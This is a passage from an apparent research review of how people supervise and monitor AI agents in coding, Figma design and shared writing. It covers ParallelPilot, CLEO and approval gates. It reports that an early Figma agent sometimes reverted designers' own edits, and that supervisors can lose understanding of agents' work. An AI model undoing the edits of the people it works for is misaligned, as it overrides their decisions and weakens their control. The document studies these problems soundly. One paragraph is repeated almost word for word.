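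Each application came with six tickets. Two required changes to the same file, two were a pair in which one depended on the other, and the remaining two were independent. Participants had 20 minutes per application and afterwards rated their experience from 1 to 7. The researchers called a difference significant only if it remained significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

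| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly missed |
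| Felt in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Successfully redirected agents when intervening (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trusted the output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |
| Felt confident delegating without watching (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.63 | No |

With ParallelPilot, participants completed 63% more tickets per minute, because they completed 36% more tickets and took about 16% less time. The 63% figure may be an underestimate, since 14 of the 16 participants completed all six tickets with ParallelPilot and had nothing left to do. Without it, eight completed all six.

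Participants' rating of the mental effort of keeping track of every agent also fell, from 4.63 to 2.75, and 14 of them preferred ParallelPilot to their usual setup. They predicted that they could comfortably supervise four agents with it in future, compared with 2.56 without it, though they had used it for only 20 minutes.

It's less clear which part of ParallelPilot helped, since participants used all of it together. Participants whose ratings of planning and isolation improved most also tended to gain most in tickets completed per minute, with a correlation of 0.62. Better ratings for monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with the number of tickets completed. The researchers treat these correlations as exploratory, and with 16 participants they could easily be due to chance. If they hold up, the dependency graph helped participants get more work done,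 while the dashboard mainly made the work more pleasant.

### Noticing more without gaining control

With ParallelPilot, participants felt much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but hardly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. Asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the setup without it.

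The rating for control rose by 0.38 points. A study of only 16 people could miss a real improvement that small, so it can't show that the tool had no effect on control. But the study was large enough to detect changes of roughly two points in noticing agents' needs, understanding dependencies and the effort of tracking, so any improvement in control was probably much smaller.

The researchers' first explanation is that knowing when to step in is different from knowing what to do. A yellow card shows the developer that an agent has stopped. But she needs to look at the code to judge whether an agent that is still working has chosen a good approach, and the summaries contain little code. The dashboard is designed to keep work moving, so it may even distract her from judging the approach. One participant noticed a tendency to "just keep going forward" and to ask fewer follow-up questions.

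If the two pricing agents in the shop had worked in parallel, both their cards would have gone from blue to green. A developer could have noticed every colour change and still had no reason to suspect that customers would see the wrong price. It makes sense that participants didn't trust the output more, since the tool showed them little about whether it was right.

The second, more worrying explanation is that participants stopped to work out what each agent was doing less often when they had the tool. Without it, they had to do this every time they switched sessions, which was tedious, but two of them said it reinforced their memory of the work. One described the change as "giving up my internal representation", and another admitted to not thinking as hard. A third compared it to an engineer becoming a manager, who thinks about goals and roadmaps and knows less of the detail when something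 goes wrong. This closely resembles the shift from active to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris suspected makes people lose awareness when a machine takes over.

The remedy depends on which of the two explanations is right. If developers lack information, designers can put the relevant code and test results one click away from each card. If developers understand less because they no longer piece the work together themselves, more information may not help, and they may need to do some of the tedious work themselves again. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. The evidence for lost understanding is a handful of interview comments, and no one tested what participants knew about the code. Participants' ratings of how well they knew what each agent was working on rose slightly, but this is only weak evidence against lost understanding, because someone can know that an agent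 is working on the shopping cart without knowing how the cart now works.

The researchers suggest letting the task determine how much detail to hide. A change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than a corrected typo, so a tool could show more of the work by default for the database change.

### Progress that an agent has to document

*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that shows a progress bar for each of many projects and tries to base reported progress on evidence. One agent drafts a checklist and gives every item a weight. A different agent does the work and, after each task, writes a "receipt" with the result, the supporting files, any obstacle and the next step. The software accepts the receipt only if the items are on the checklist and the files are in the project and match their digital fingerprints. The dark part of the bar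 shows progress backed by receipts, and a lighter part shows progress an agent has only estimated.

Suppose 30 test runs together count for 30% of a project's total. A receipt shows that finished runs have risen from 17 to 23, so the bar moves up six points, from 58.4% to 64.4%. The user can open the files to see where the six points came from. If one of those files changes later, the software flags the project.

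This is better than a green card because the developer can trace the claim to something she can inspect. The checklist can also include work that is easy to forget. In one of the team's hardware projects, all 30 checks of individual components had passed, but the bar stood at 25% because the components still had to work together. The fingerprints, however, only prove that the files haven't changed. In the shop, both pricing agents could have submitted accurate receipts for passing tests. The bar would have revealed the stale price only if someone had added "run a sale with the cache switched on" to the checklist.

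About 30 members of Ye and colleagues' own lab use the system. One workspace had 36 projects, ten of which were blocked or waiting for a decision. The team plans to compare the dashboard with an ordinary project table, but so far the only evidence is their own experience. They built it for people who oversee many separate projects, where agents are much less likely to interfere with each other's work.

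### How far to trust the results

The improvement in awareness was measured only by participants' own ratings, and they may have been generous to the new setup because they knew which one it was. Still, at least part of the 2.56-point rise is probably real, since the rise is so large and a blinking yellow card is hard to miss. A more reliable measure would be how long each agent waited for an answer, which Cummings and Mitchell recorded for their drones.

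 A sturdier measure would be how long each agent waited for an answer, which is what Cummings and Mitchell recorded for their drones.

The count of completed tickets is more objective. The researchers compared screen recordings with the code to confirm that participants had made the changes they reported. But participants didn't have to review or merge the code in either setup, so the 63% describes only how fast they produced changes, some of which might not have passed review.

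Some developers are limited by how much they can review. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* quotes a developer who has come to like working with parallel agents but can review and land only one significant change at a time. He gives the other agents research and maintenance tasks that need little of his attention. If a developer like him produced changes 63% faster, he would mostly have more changes waiting for review.

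Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, also found that supervision involves much more than keeping agents busy. They watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own tasks, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers condensed the diagrams into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating instructions for later use. In online discussions among developers, they found that several stages required maintaining an understanding of the agents' work. ParallelPilot's experiment covered planning, monitoring and waiting well, but largely left out reviewing, where a lack of understanding would be most likely to show.

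The comparison is also harder to interpret because the experiment left out merging. ParallelPilot gave each agent its own copy of the repository, and combining the copies takes time, which could have reduced the tool's advantage. But the tool also kept agents from changing the same file at once, so its users might have had fewer conflicts to settle, which could have increased the advantage.

All the participants worked for one company, and most were new to parallel agents. Experienced developers who already plan and isolate their sessions may have less to gain. Twenty minutes is also short enough for people to remember what each agent is doing without much help. Over a full day with interruptions, the logs might be more useful than they were here, and any loss of understanding might do more harm.

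Finally, before using ParallelPilot, participants watched a five-minute video that introduced the five practices and the software, and then tried the setup with a researcher. They had no such lesson before working without the tool. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to check for shared files and dependencies before starting any agents, which a developer can do without special software.

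Six of the eight participants who used ParallelPilot first reported applying what they had learned when they later worked without it. They asked the coding assistant which tasks would touch the same files and which had to come first. This may have improved their work without the tool, in which case the study understates ParallelPilot's advantage. The researchers found no significant difference in ratings between first and second sessions, but they acknowledge that their sample is too small to rule out such an effect.

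The six developers could have picked up the habit from the video or from using the dependency graph. To find out which, an experimenter could show everyone the video but give only half of them the tool. If the developers without the tool did nearly as well, a short lesson would provide most of the benefit with much less effort.

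## Designers editing a canvas while an agent works on it

ParallelPilot's users followed their agents through cards and summaries, which showed little of the work. Designers can follow an agent more directly because they can see the picture change as the agent edits it. In Figma, a widely used design tool, several people can open the same file, see each other's cursors and edit a shared drawing surface called the canvas.

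*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which an AI agent edited that canvas directly instead of replying in comments. The studies show what happens when a person and an agent edit the same design at the same time, but each session had only one designer and one agent, so they don't show how a person supervises several agents.

### Watching the agent build a page

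The agent in the first study was a Figma plug-in. A designer pressed a record button, spoke a request such as "make this larger" and clicked on whatever it concerned. The agent drafted a one- or two-line plan and carried it out using a set of 38 ordinary design operations, such as drawing a rectangle, changing a font or moving an element into a frame. After each round of operations, it compared the canvas with the plan, then either stopped or began another round, up to ten in total. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025.

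This agent built the screen while designers watched, whereas most design agents deliver a finished screen. When a designer asked for a colour variation of a section, the agent copied the section and then recoloured the copy piece by piece. A small character floated beside whatever the agent was changing and displayed a short message describing the step. The character gave designers some workspace awareness, as a colleague's cursor does.

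Ten professional designers spent 15 minutes designing one section of a web page with an agent and 25 minutes designing a whole page, then gave interviews. All ten said they felt they were working with the agent rather than delegating to it. One said they could see it creating a button and didn't have to "read paragraphs" to know what was happening. Designers noticed before the agent finished that it had misread a request or that their own instructions were unclear. They also planned their own work around the agent's. One saw which direction it was taking with the opening section and started looking for reference images for the next one.

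In Endsley's model, anticipating the agent's actions is projection. The evidence comes from interviews, though, so it shows that the designers felt able to do this but not how often they were right.

### Why designers stopped stepping in

Watching the agent also made the designers want to join in. Eight of them said seeing the work unfold made them more aware of how they wanted it done. They wanted to copy half-finished elements into their own designs, help with related elements, or demonstrate a change by making it themselves.

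The agent couldn't handle designers editing while it worked, because it tracked changes to the canvas without separating theirs from its own. Suppose the agent is building a banner for an online shop's sale page, and the designer enlarges the heading while the agent places a button. At its next check, the agent finds the heading larger than it left it, and may treat this as an error and shrink the heading back. Son and colleagues report that the agent sometimes reverted designers' edits like this and sometimes misinterpreted them.

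The fault resembles the one in Sim's first version, but better merging software wouldn't have helped, because the designer's edit reached the canvas intact and the agent then undid it with a valid edit.

Designers who ran into this avoided intervening, even though the visible steps helped them see good moments to do so, and saved their ideas for the interview. Six participants also said they were already reluctant to interrupt agents, because experience with other products had made them fear that a change midway would derail the whole job.

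### How CLEO tells a designer's edits from its own

For the second study, the researchers built CLEO (Collaborative Linked Executive Operator). A designer calls it by name and can add spoken instructions while it works or stop it with a button. The designer can also edit anything on the canvas, including the element CLEO is working on.

To allow this, the researchers added three steps, each performed by a language model with written instructions. When a designer makes a new request, one step compares the canvas with how CLEO last left it. CLEO was idle in between, so any difference is the designer's work. While CLEO is running, another compares the results of its operations with what is on the canvas, and writes separate summaries of what the agent and the designer did. The third reads those summaries and decides whether to revise the plan.

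The paper gives the example of a designer who recolours a title while CLEO works on a menu. With some details filled in, the sequence is:

1. CLEO's plan is to build a simple header with a menu. The title is black, and CLEO is adding the menu items.
2. The designer turns the title blue.
3. CLEO finishes its round of operations. Its own operations account for the menu items but not for the blue title, so it attributes the colour to the designer.
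4. CLEO checks whether a blue title contradicts the plan. It doesn't, so the plan stays the same.
5. CLEO works out what is still missing. Its instructions forbid it to delete or revert the designer's changes unless the designer asks.
6. In the next round, CLEO treats blue as a key colour and adds blue decorative lines.

Son and colleagues describe this as CLEO updating its plan to fit the designer's edit, but the instructions they published suggest a simpler process. The model is supposed to return exactly the same plan in most cases, and not to change it for minor styling. The plan changes only if an edit contradicts its overall direction, for instance if the designer deletes the menu and starts drawing a sidebar. The blue probably influenced the later steps because the summary of the designer's edits stayed in the main model's input.

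This caution is sensible, since an agent that revised its plan after every small adjustment might never finish. But it makes some feedback easy to miss. When a designer widens the gap between two buttons, the edit alone doesn't show whether they only want to fix those two or are showing how far apart all the buttons should be.

CLEO can also miss edits. Elements in Figma can sit inside other elements, such as a label inside a button inside a menu, and CLEO gets detailed data only on the top level. It has to compare images of the canvas to find deeper changes, which may be harder to detect, according to its instructions.

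Judging by the published instructions, the comparison can also miss a designer's edit. Suppose the designer turns the title blue, and a second later CLEO carries out an operation it had already chosen, which makes the title black. The canvas now matches CLEO's record of its own work, and nothing indicates that the title was ever blue, so CLEO would not detect the designer's edit. This would be a lost update, and the designer would have to notice it without help.

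### What designers did while CLEO worked

The second study involved twelve designers who had at least two years of professional experience and already used AI in their work. After half an hour of practice, they spent 30 minutes filling an empty section of a portfolio site to match the rest, and 40 minutes designing a start-up's web page from scratch. On the second day, the researchers showed them recordings and timelines of the session and asked why they had acted as they did.

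The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns, each lasting from when CLEO started on a request until it finished or the designer stopped it. They sorted the designers' actions into five categories. The totals below are sums of figures in the paper's breakdown of the turns. The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often took several kinds of action in one turn.

| Category | What the designer did | Turns | Share of turns |
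|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Watched CLEO work | 179 | 70% |
| Hands-off | Did something else without watching | 177 | 69% |
| Concurrent | Worked directly on or with what CLEO was making | 86 | 34% |
| Directive | Gave CLEO further spoken instructions | 68 | 27% |
| Terminating | Stopped CLEO | 18 | 7% |

Concurrent work occurred in 33.73% of turns. (An earlier version of the paper, with ten designers and 214 turns, reported 31.8%.) During concurrent work, some designers copied elements CLEO had just made and used them in their own designs. Others took over an element to finish it themselves, edited it together with CLEO, or made a change to show what they wanted.

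The figure is a share of turns, not of time, and a turn counts even if the designer changed only one thing. In 54 of the 86 turns, the designer also spent some of the time not watching, and in 45 they also gave spoken instructions. In just 14 turns, the designer did nothing except watch and join in. Working side by side was usually a brief part of a turn in which the designer also did other things. Designers left CLEO entirely alone in 76 turns, about three in ten of all turns.

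### What made them step in

Designers always watched CLEO before joining in, redirecting it or stopping it. Son and colleagues identified six triggers, which are events that happened while a designer was watching and prompted them to act.

| Trigger | What happened | What the designer then did |
|---|---|---|
| Idea spark | CLEO's unfinished work gave the designer a new idea | Joined in |
| Need for an early result | The designer wanted to see or use the result before CLEO finished | Joined in |
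| Readiness for detail | The design had reached the stage where it needed fine adjustments | Joined in |
| Misread task | CLEO followed a reasonable interpretation that wasn't the intended one | Joined in, redirected or stopped CLEO |
| Drop in quality | CLEO became too slow or its work too poor | Joined in, redirected or stopped CLEO |
| New task | The designer thought of something else for CLEO to do | Redirected or stopped CLEO |

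Only two of the six triggers involve CLEO doing something wrong. An alert for stalled agents, like ParallelPilot's yellow card, would catch very few of these moments. It might catch a severe slowdown but not a misread task, because an agent that has misunderstood a request keeps working normally.

The same trigger could lead to different actions, which the researchers attribute to four enabling factors. One is whether the designer knew what CLEO could do. Those who didn't often watched until it finished to see how well it would do, even when they saw something they might have corrected. In 36 turns (14%), the designer only watched.

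How designers worked with CLEO also depended on how important their own work was at that moment. If their work needed full concentration, they left CLEO alone. If it was about as important as CLEO's task or slightly more so, they tended to give spoken instructions. They joined in by hand when they had no other work to do.

How designers intervened also depended on which way of expressing a change was easiest. Three designers adjusted the spacing between navigation buttons themselves because that was simpler than describing it. Asking CLEO was easier when they wanted a design to follow a reference image. Designers who weren't sure how to intervene stopped CLEO. The last factor was whether they expected an intervention to work. They stopped CLEO if they thought it couldn't do the task even with their help.

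Son and colleagues combined the triggers and factors into a decision model. Suppose a designer has asked CLEO for a sale banner and knows that it makes decent banners. Her own work is urgent, so she doesn't watch. Once the urgent part is done, she looks over and sees that CLEO is building the banner around a photograph, though she wanted a drawing. If she has nothing else to do and can easily swap the picture, she does it herself. If she still has work of her own, she tells CLEO to change it. While CLEO continues, she weighs her work against its task again and may go back to ignoring CLEO. If she gives CLEO a completely new task, the process starts again.

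A designer can also see a reason to intervene and decide not to. Two designers did this because they had their own work to do and felt that correcting CLEO was too much trouble. Better alerts wouldn't always change the outcome, since the supervisor may already have noticed the problem.

The researchers revised the model until it accounted for every turn they had recorded. It describes these sessions carefully, but its fit to them can't show that it would predict what other designers do. The model's explanation of why designers acted as they did is based on interviews held a day or more after the sessions. The recordings helped designers remember what they had done, but some may have worked out a reason only when a researcher asked.

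### Awareness in both directions

The two studies suggest that a designer needs to see what the agent is doing, and that the agent needs accurate information about what the designer has changed. Without that information about the designer's changes, the designer can notice a problem early and still be unable to fix it safely. The clearest evidence comes from the first study, where designers could follow the agent well but learned not to touch the canvas while it was working.

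Designers joined in during a third of CLEO's turns, but its method of attributing edits may not be the reason. Participants in the second study had half an hour to practise, and they could also call the agent by name, add instructions midway and stop it. Any of these could have made them more willing to step in. A fairer test would have the same designers use CLEO with and without its method of attributing edits, then count how often they intervened and how often the agent undid their work.

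Son and colleagues set out to learn when and why designers intervene, so they didn't measure how accurately CLEO identified human edits. They could have measured this in the interviews by asking designers what they had meant by each edit and comparing the answers with CLEO's summaries. They also didn't test whether working concurrently produced better designs, saved time or improved designers' knowledge of what was on the canvas.

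A designer also needs to know how the agent has interpreted an edit. After each round, CLEO displays a message of fewer than ten words, which mainly describes its own actions and only sometimes mentions the designer's changes. The designer who widened the gap between two buttons may not find out whether CLEO took the change as an example until the next buttons appear. Several participants wanted to move the agent's marker themselves, either dragging it away to make the agent work elsewhere or placing it beside an element to make the agent concentrate on it. This would replace some of CLEO's guesswork with a clear instruction, but it is only a suggestion so far.

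Designers could follow CLEO partly because it worked in visible steps at a speed they could keep up with. A faster agent would deliver results sooner but be harder to follow, and the researchers leave open how to balance speed with ease of following. For writing and coding, where agents produce text much faster than people can read it, they suggest summaries that users can expand for more detail. ParallelPilot's layered logs do something similar.

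### Several agents on one canvas

Figma later introduced its own agent on 20 May 2026 and planned to roll it out as a beta over the following weeks, according to Design Compass' *Figma Unveils AI Agent Inside Canvas* (2026). Figma says users can run several agents at once, each on a different task, on the canvas they share with colleagues, as reported in The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you*. heise online's *Figma expands screen design app with AI agent* reports that Figma also intends the agent to be part of the joint work of design, product and development teams. Figma is therefore already offering the arrangement that the CLEO studies left out.

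CLEO's method would need changes to work with several agents or people on one canvas. It assumes that the designer made every change the agent didn't. Suppose two such agents work on the sale page, one on the banner and the other on the product cards. If the card agent changes the background colour of the whole page, the banner agent attributes the change to the designer, and its instructions forbid it to undo the change. The banner agent would then treat the card agent's mistake as the designer's decision, and both agents might continue building on it. Edits by different people would cause a similar problem, because CLEO puts them all in one category.

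Software could avoid this by labelling each edit with its author as the edit is made, so no agent has to work it out afterwards. The labels wouldn't settle whose edit should stand if two agents disagreed about something the designer hadn't specified.

The designer's behaviour would probably change too. The designers in the study watched before they intervened, and joined in by hand when they had no other work. A designer with four agents on the canvas nearly always has other work, and can look closely at only one agent at a time. If the decision model still holds, she would join in less often and rely more on instructions. She would also miss more triggers. Software could alert her when an agent stopped, but detecting that an unfinished banner might give her a better idea would be much harder.

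Giving each agent its own frame would prevent many collisions. The designer would still have to compare the frames to make sure they look like parts of one design, unlike the bird and background in Cognition's example.

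## Writing teams sharing agents in one document

CLEO edited the canvas directly, so it had to work out which edits were the designer's. A writing team can avoid this problem by not letting its agents edit the text. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) presents an editor in which several people can type at once, as in Sim, and share AI agents that respond only in comments.

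### Profiles and tasks that everyone can see

Most AI writing tools serve one person. When a co-writer copies a paragraph into a chatbot and pastes the answer back, the others don't see the request or the reason for the change. Lehmann and colleagues brought the agents into the document by adding agent profiles and tasks that the whole team can see and edit.

An agent profile works like a CV, with fields for the agent's name, role, expertise, skills and notes. The software includes the profile in the language model's instructions, so anyone who edits the profile changes how the agent behaves for the whole team. Writers can start from presets such as a reviewer or an English teacher. The software adds a short summary of each agent and a log of the tasks it has run, so co-writers can see what a colleague's agent is for.

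A task is a stored instruction, such as "shorten the long sentences", that anyone in the team can edit, assign to an agent and run again. Writers can start it by hand or set it to start automatically, such as when everyone has gone offline or nobody has typed for two minutes.

Lehmann and colleagues used comments partly because earlier research on collaborative writing found that people can take an edit to their text as criticism. That research recommended presenting revisions as possibilities, especially among people who don't know each other well. Comments are also familiar to writers and leave the final decision to them.

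### From a task to an accepted edit

Suppose Mira and Ben are writing a report on the online shop's summer sale. Mira creates a reviewer agent called Sceptic, gives it the task "tone down claims that lack evidence", and presses the play button.

1. The software sends the report, the profile and the task to the language model. The model returns the passages where the task applies, each with a reason and a confidence score from 0 to 1.
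2. The software discards passages that score below 0.8 and passages that already have a comment.
3. For each remaining passage, the model writes a suggestion and the software attaches it as a comment. One suggestion is a more cautious version of Ben's sentence "The sale won us many loyal customers".
4. Ben opens the comment, compares the two versions side by side and replaces his sentence. The new text appears in colour, and he can still edit it.
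5. Ben clicks "approve", which finalises the change and closes the comment.

For a quick request, a writer can select a sentence and tag an agent in a comment. The agent replies in the same thread, where the writer can ask for a better version or tag another agent to respond to the first. Each thread shows who asked, what they wanted, which agent answered and which part of the text the request concerns, so the team can use it to answer several of Gutwin and Greenberg's questions about workspace awareness.

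### Who used whose agents

Thirty people in 14 teams, mostly students and staff from a few universities, used the editor for a week and then gave interviews. Nine teams worked on their own texts, and the other five wrote an essay about AI in daily life. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The software failed to log one team's activity, so most counts below cover 13 teams.

The teams created 39 agents, just under three each. Anyone could edit any agent's profile, but participants made only eleven edits, ten of them to agents they had created themselves. When participants started a task by hand, it was their own 85% of the time. On its own, the small number of edits is weak evidence of a norm against editing other people's agents, since creators rarely edited their own either. But in the interviews, members of all but two teams described agents and tasks as belonging to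 whoever had made them. One participant didn't want to come back to an agent that a colleague had changed, and another thought of her partner's agents as more or less being him.

Members of 11 teams explicitly said, however, that using a colleague's agent was fine. Participants also acted on suggestions that others had requested. They accepted 136 suggestions in threads that a person had started, and in 48 of these cases, someone else had started the thread.

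Lehmann and colleagues see this as an extension of how people already write together. Co-writers tend to treat some parts of a text as someone's territory, and these teams treated profiles the same way. The teams regarded the agents as tools rather than team members, and one team pointed out that an agent can't take responsibility for a mistake.

This norm is considerate, but it could leave a gap in supervision. If Sceptic keeps objecting to good sentences, Ben can ignore its comments, but he probably won't correct its profile. Mira, who could correct it, may never learn about the problem. Lehmann and colleagues suggest comparing a version that shows who owns each agent with one that requires the whole team to confirm a new agent before using it.

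Participants also wanted to decide when agents worked. Only 7 of the 67 tasks had an automatic trigger, and one participant hated the idea of an agent "doing stuff when I was not there". Another said people always fear that their documents will change. These agents couldn't change the text without a person's approval, yet 7 of the 30 participants didn't feel in control of it.

Automatic tasks were also easy to miss. One participant thought a task had produced nothing and found the result only later. Another used the offline trigger to have an agent summarise what had happened since the last visit, which helped with workspace awareness.

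The study shows how academic teams divided control of their agents over one week. It didn't compare the editor with another tool or measure the quality of the texts, so it doesn't show whether sharing agents helped the teams write better or faster.

### Agents that discuss the text with each other

In Lehmann and colleagues' editor, agents work when someone tags them or sets up a task. *DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension to the document editor Notion in which agents also start discussions on their own. One person writes with a group of agents that have different viewpoints, such as a budget-conscious manager and an event planner who wants excitement.

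When the writer changes a paragraph and pauses for two seconds, the software picks at least three relevant agents. Each agent gives the paragraph three scores from 0 to 1, for how much it needs new ideas, a discussion of alternatives and an evaluation. If the agents' average score for any of these exceeds 0.75, they start talking, and a bubble beside the paragraph shows the topic and who is taking part. For example, "discussion" scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 average 0.8, so a discussion begins.

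A moderator, which is also a language model, then chooses the next speaker, asks the writer a question or ends the discussion. The writer can join in, add or remove agents, or drag a message into the document, where the software adapts it to the surrounding text. This edit may start another discussion.

Writers don't have to tell the agents what they are working on, because the agents can follow changes to the document (called "feedthrough"). But the software decides whether a discussion is needed mainly from the changed paragraph and the text around it, so an edit that contradicts something ten pages away might not trigger one.

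Lee and colleagues tested DocuTeam by asking 20 people to improve two partly written event plans, with 30 minutes for each. Participants used DocuTeam for one plan and, for the other, a version in which the agents talked in a side panel and only when asked. The researchers varied the order, and two experienced event organisers rated the 40 plans without knowing which version the participants had used.

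| Measure (average) | Side panel | DocuTeam | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the plan (1–5) | 2.68 | 3.20 | Yes |
| Relevance (1–5) | 2.78 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Specificity (1–5) | 2.28 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Workability (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.40 | No |
| Messages sent to steer the agents | 5.0 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Words added or changed | 323 | 449 | Yes |
| Agents' messages used in the plan | 9.0 | 12.3 | Yes |
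| Workload rating | 4.26 | 4.65 | No |
| Confidence in the plan (1–7) | 4.40 | 4.35 | No |

Of the four quality ratings, specificity showed the most convincing improvement. The results for novelty and relevance only just reached significance (p = 0.047 and 0.048) and would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four qualities. Participants wrote more with DocuTeam, and longer plans tend to contain more detail, so the agents may have helped mainly by getting people to write more. The two versions differed in where the discussions appeared and in whether agents could start them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

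Participants said they spent less effort directing the agents but had more to read, and one felt overwhelmed by information arriving from several places. The average workload rating was slightly higher with DocuTeam. The difference wasn't significant, but a study of only 20 people could have missed a moderate increase.

The organisers rated the DocuTeam plans higher, but participants were no more confident in them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents' objections made participants think more critically, which improved the plans but left participants less sure of them.

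All five groups in an earlier design workshop had asked for summaries of the discussions. To the researchers' surprise, all but two participants in the experiment barely looked at them, because they wanted to follow the argument itself. ParallelPilot relies heavily on summaries, so its designers should check whether people read them as well as whether they like them. Reading whole discussions was feasible in a 30-minute session with one document, but it would take far longer with several.

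### When more collaborators make the result worse

A DocuTeam user makes every decision alone, but when several people work with an agent, they also have to coordinate with each other. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this in 1,482 simulated sessions. The simulated human collaborators ran on the same language model as the agent, DeepSeek V3.2, with instructions to act as a data specialist or a researcher.

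Each team answered questions about archaeological data, such as the century in which copper first peaked. Its members could send messages, run analyses and edit a shared answer, which another language model scored from 0 to 1. The researchers tested 13 set-ups on 38 questions, three times each.

The researchers also tried two ways of giving the teams more structure. With shared memory, the team began by writing down who knew what, whom to trust on which matters, how to divide the work and what evidence the answer needed. With approval gates, some actions took effect only after a particular collaborator approved them. Teams with both chose for themselves which actions needed approval and from whom, while the researchers made those choices for teams that had only gates.

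| Team | No added structure | Shared memory only | Gates only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Agent and data specialist | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Without added structure, the teams of three did worst, even though they exchanged the most messages. On the copper question, the agent smoothed the data before looking for peaks and answered the 9th century BCE; the reference answer was the 35th century BCE. The simulated data specialist had given useful advice, asking for broader evidence and a check that the answer fitted the question, but nothing stopped the agent from carrying on. In a session with both kinds of structure, the specialist checked the method before the agent edited the answer.

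Shared memory and gates together raised the score of the three-member teams from 0.63 to 0.76. These teams took about as many actions as before but sent 18 messages instead of 6. The extra messages add little work for a language model, but people would have to read and answer them.

The other differences are less certain, because each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07. The best teams scored only 0.05 higher than the agent alone, and their answers were somewhat less well supported by the evidence they had gathered. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that structure can repair a badly coordinated team than that a well-coordinated team beats a single agent.

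It's also unclear how far the results apply to people. Kotalwar and colleagues cite earlier findings that simulated collaborators reproduce important patterns in how people behave. Real people have also used the study's environment, *Collaborative Gym* (2024), to work with an agent on travel plans, data analysis and literature reviews. But a simulated approver doesn't get bored or put off answering. The simulated humans also had a record of only their own actions and the team's messages, while the agent had a record of everything. A person with the document open would see the others' edits arrive. Some of the poor coordination may therefore come from how little workspace awareness the simulated humans had.

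### Comments that nobody reads

Approval gates and comments both let a person decide before anything changes. Unlike a comment, which can stay unread in the margin, a gate holds up the action until someone answers.

In Lehmann and colleagues' study, agents left 376 comments while running tasks, and participants accepted 16 suggestions from them, or about 4%. The true share may be slightly higher because the 16 excludes the team without logs. The 92 comments that participants wrote led to most of the 136 accepted suggestions mentioned earlier, often several in one thread. Participants had asked for these suggestions, and the replies appeared in the passage they were working on. The agents' own comments could appear anywhere, and participants who felt overwhelmed ignored some of them. Some of the ignored suggestions were probably poor, but nobody checked how many were worth accepting.

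A writer who stops reading comments does no damage to the text, unlike Turan's simulated reviewer, who let dangerous actions through when she got tired. But useful warnings go unread. Ben may miss Sceptic's comment about a false claim in the sale report if Sceptic also makes thirty trivial remarks about the report.

Comments also go out of date. Participants took an average of two minutes to accept a reply to their own comment and an hour to accept a reply to a colleague's, where the longest delay was almost 23 hours. Suppose Sceptic suggests a new version of a paragraph that says the sale brought in 400 customers. That evening, Mira corrects the number to 340. The next morning, Ben accepts Sceptic's version, and the paragraph says 400 again. Mira's correction has become a lost update, even though the live merging worked and a person approved the change. Ben could notice this in the side-by-side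 view, but only if he compares the numbers as well as the wording. The study didn't measure how often this happened.

Because the software skips passages that already have a comment, a remark Sceptic made on Monday could also prevent it from commenting on the same paragraph on Thursday, when the paragraph may have a different problem.

Lehmann and colleagues propose hiding suggestions about the whole document until a writer asks for them, then showing them one at a time. This would make the suggestions less overwhelming but wouldn't keep them up to date. To flag outdated suggestions, the software could record which version of a paragraph the agent read and warn the writer if someone has changed it since. DocuTeam adapts a message to the surrounding text when the writer drags it into the document, which may fix the wording but not a suggestion based on an outdated number.

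Teams could also reserve comments for changes that need a decision. If an agent corrected spelling directly and the writers reviewed its changes afterwards, they would have fewer comments to read and be more likely to notice a comment about a false claim.

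## Practitioners who supervise more agents than they can watch

Some programmers let dozens of agents change code directly, faster than anyone could read it. This is riskier than having agents comment on a document, since a writing team can ignore the comments without damaging the text. The programmers have to choose what to check themselves and what to leave to software or other agents.

Two practitioners have described how they supervise more agents than they can watch. One converted a large program to another language, and the other runs a one-person company. Their accounts are self-reports without control groups, so they show what is possible and what can go wrong, but not how much the supervision method contributed to the results. A broader study, of 802 developers at one company, examines how human review changes as AI writes more of the code.

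### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles files and runs tests. Its Zig code suffered from memory errors, such as using a piece of memory after the program had released it. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these errors before the program can run. (A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can execute.)

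In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes using AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though nobody tested this. Sumner isn't a neutral source, because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model he used.

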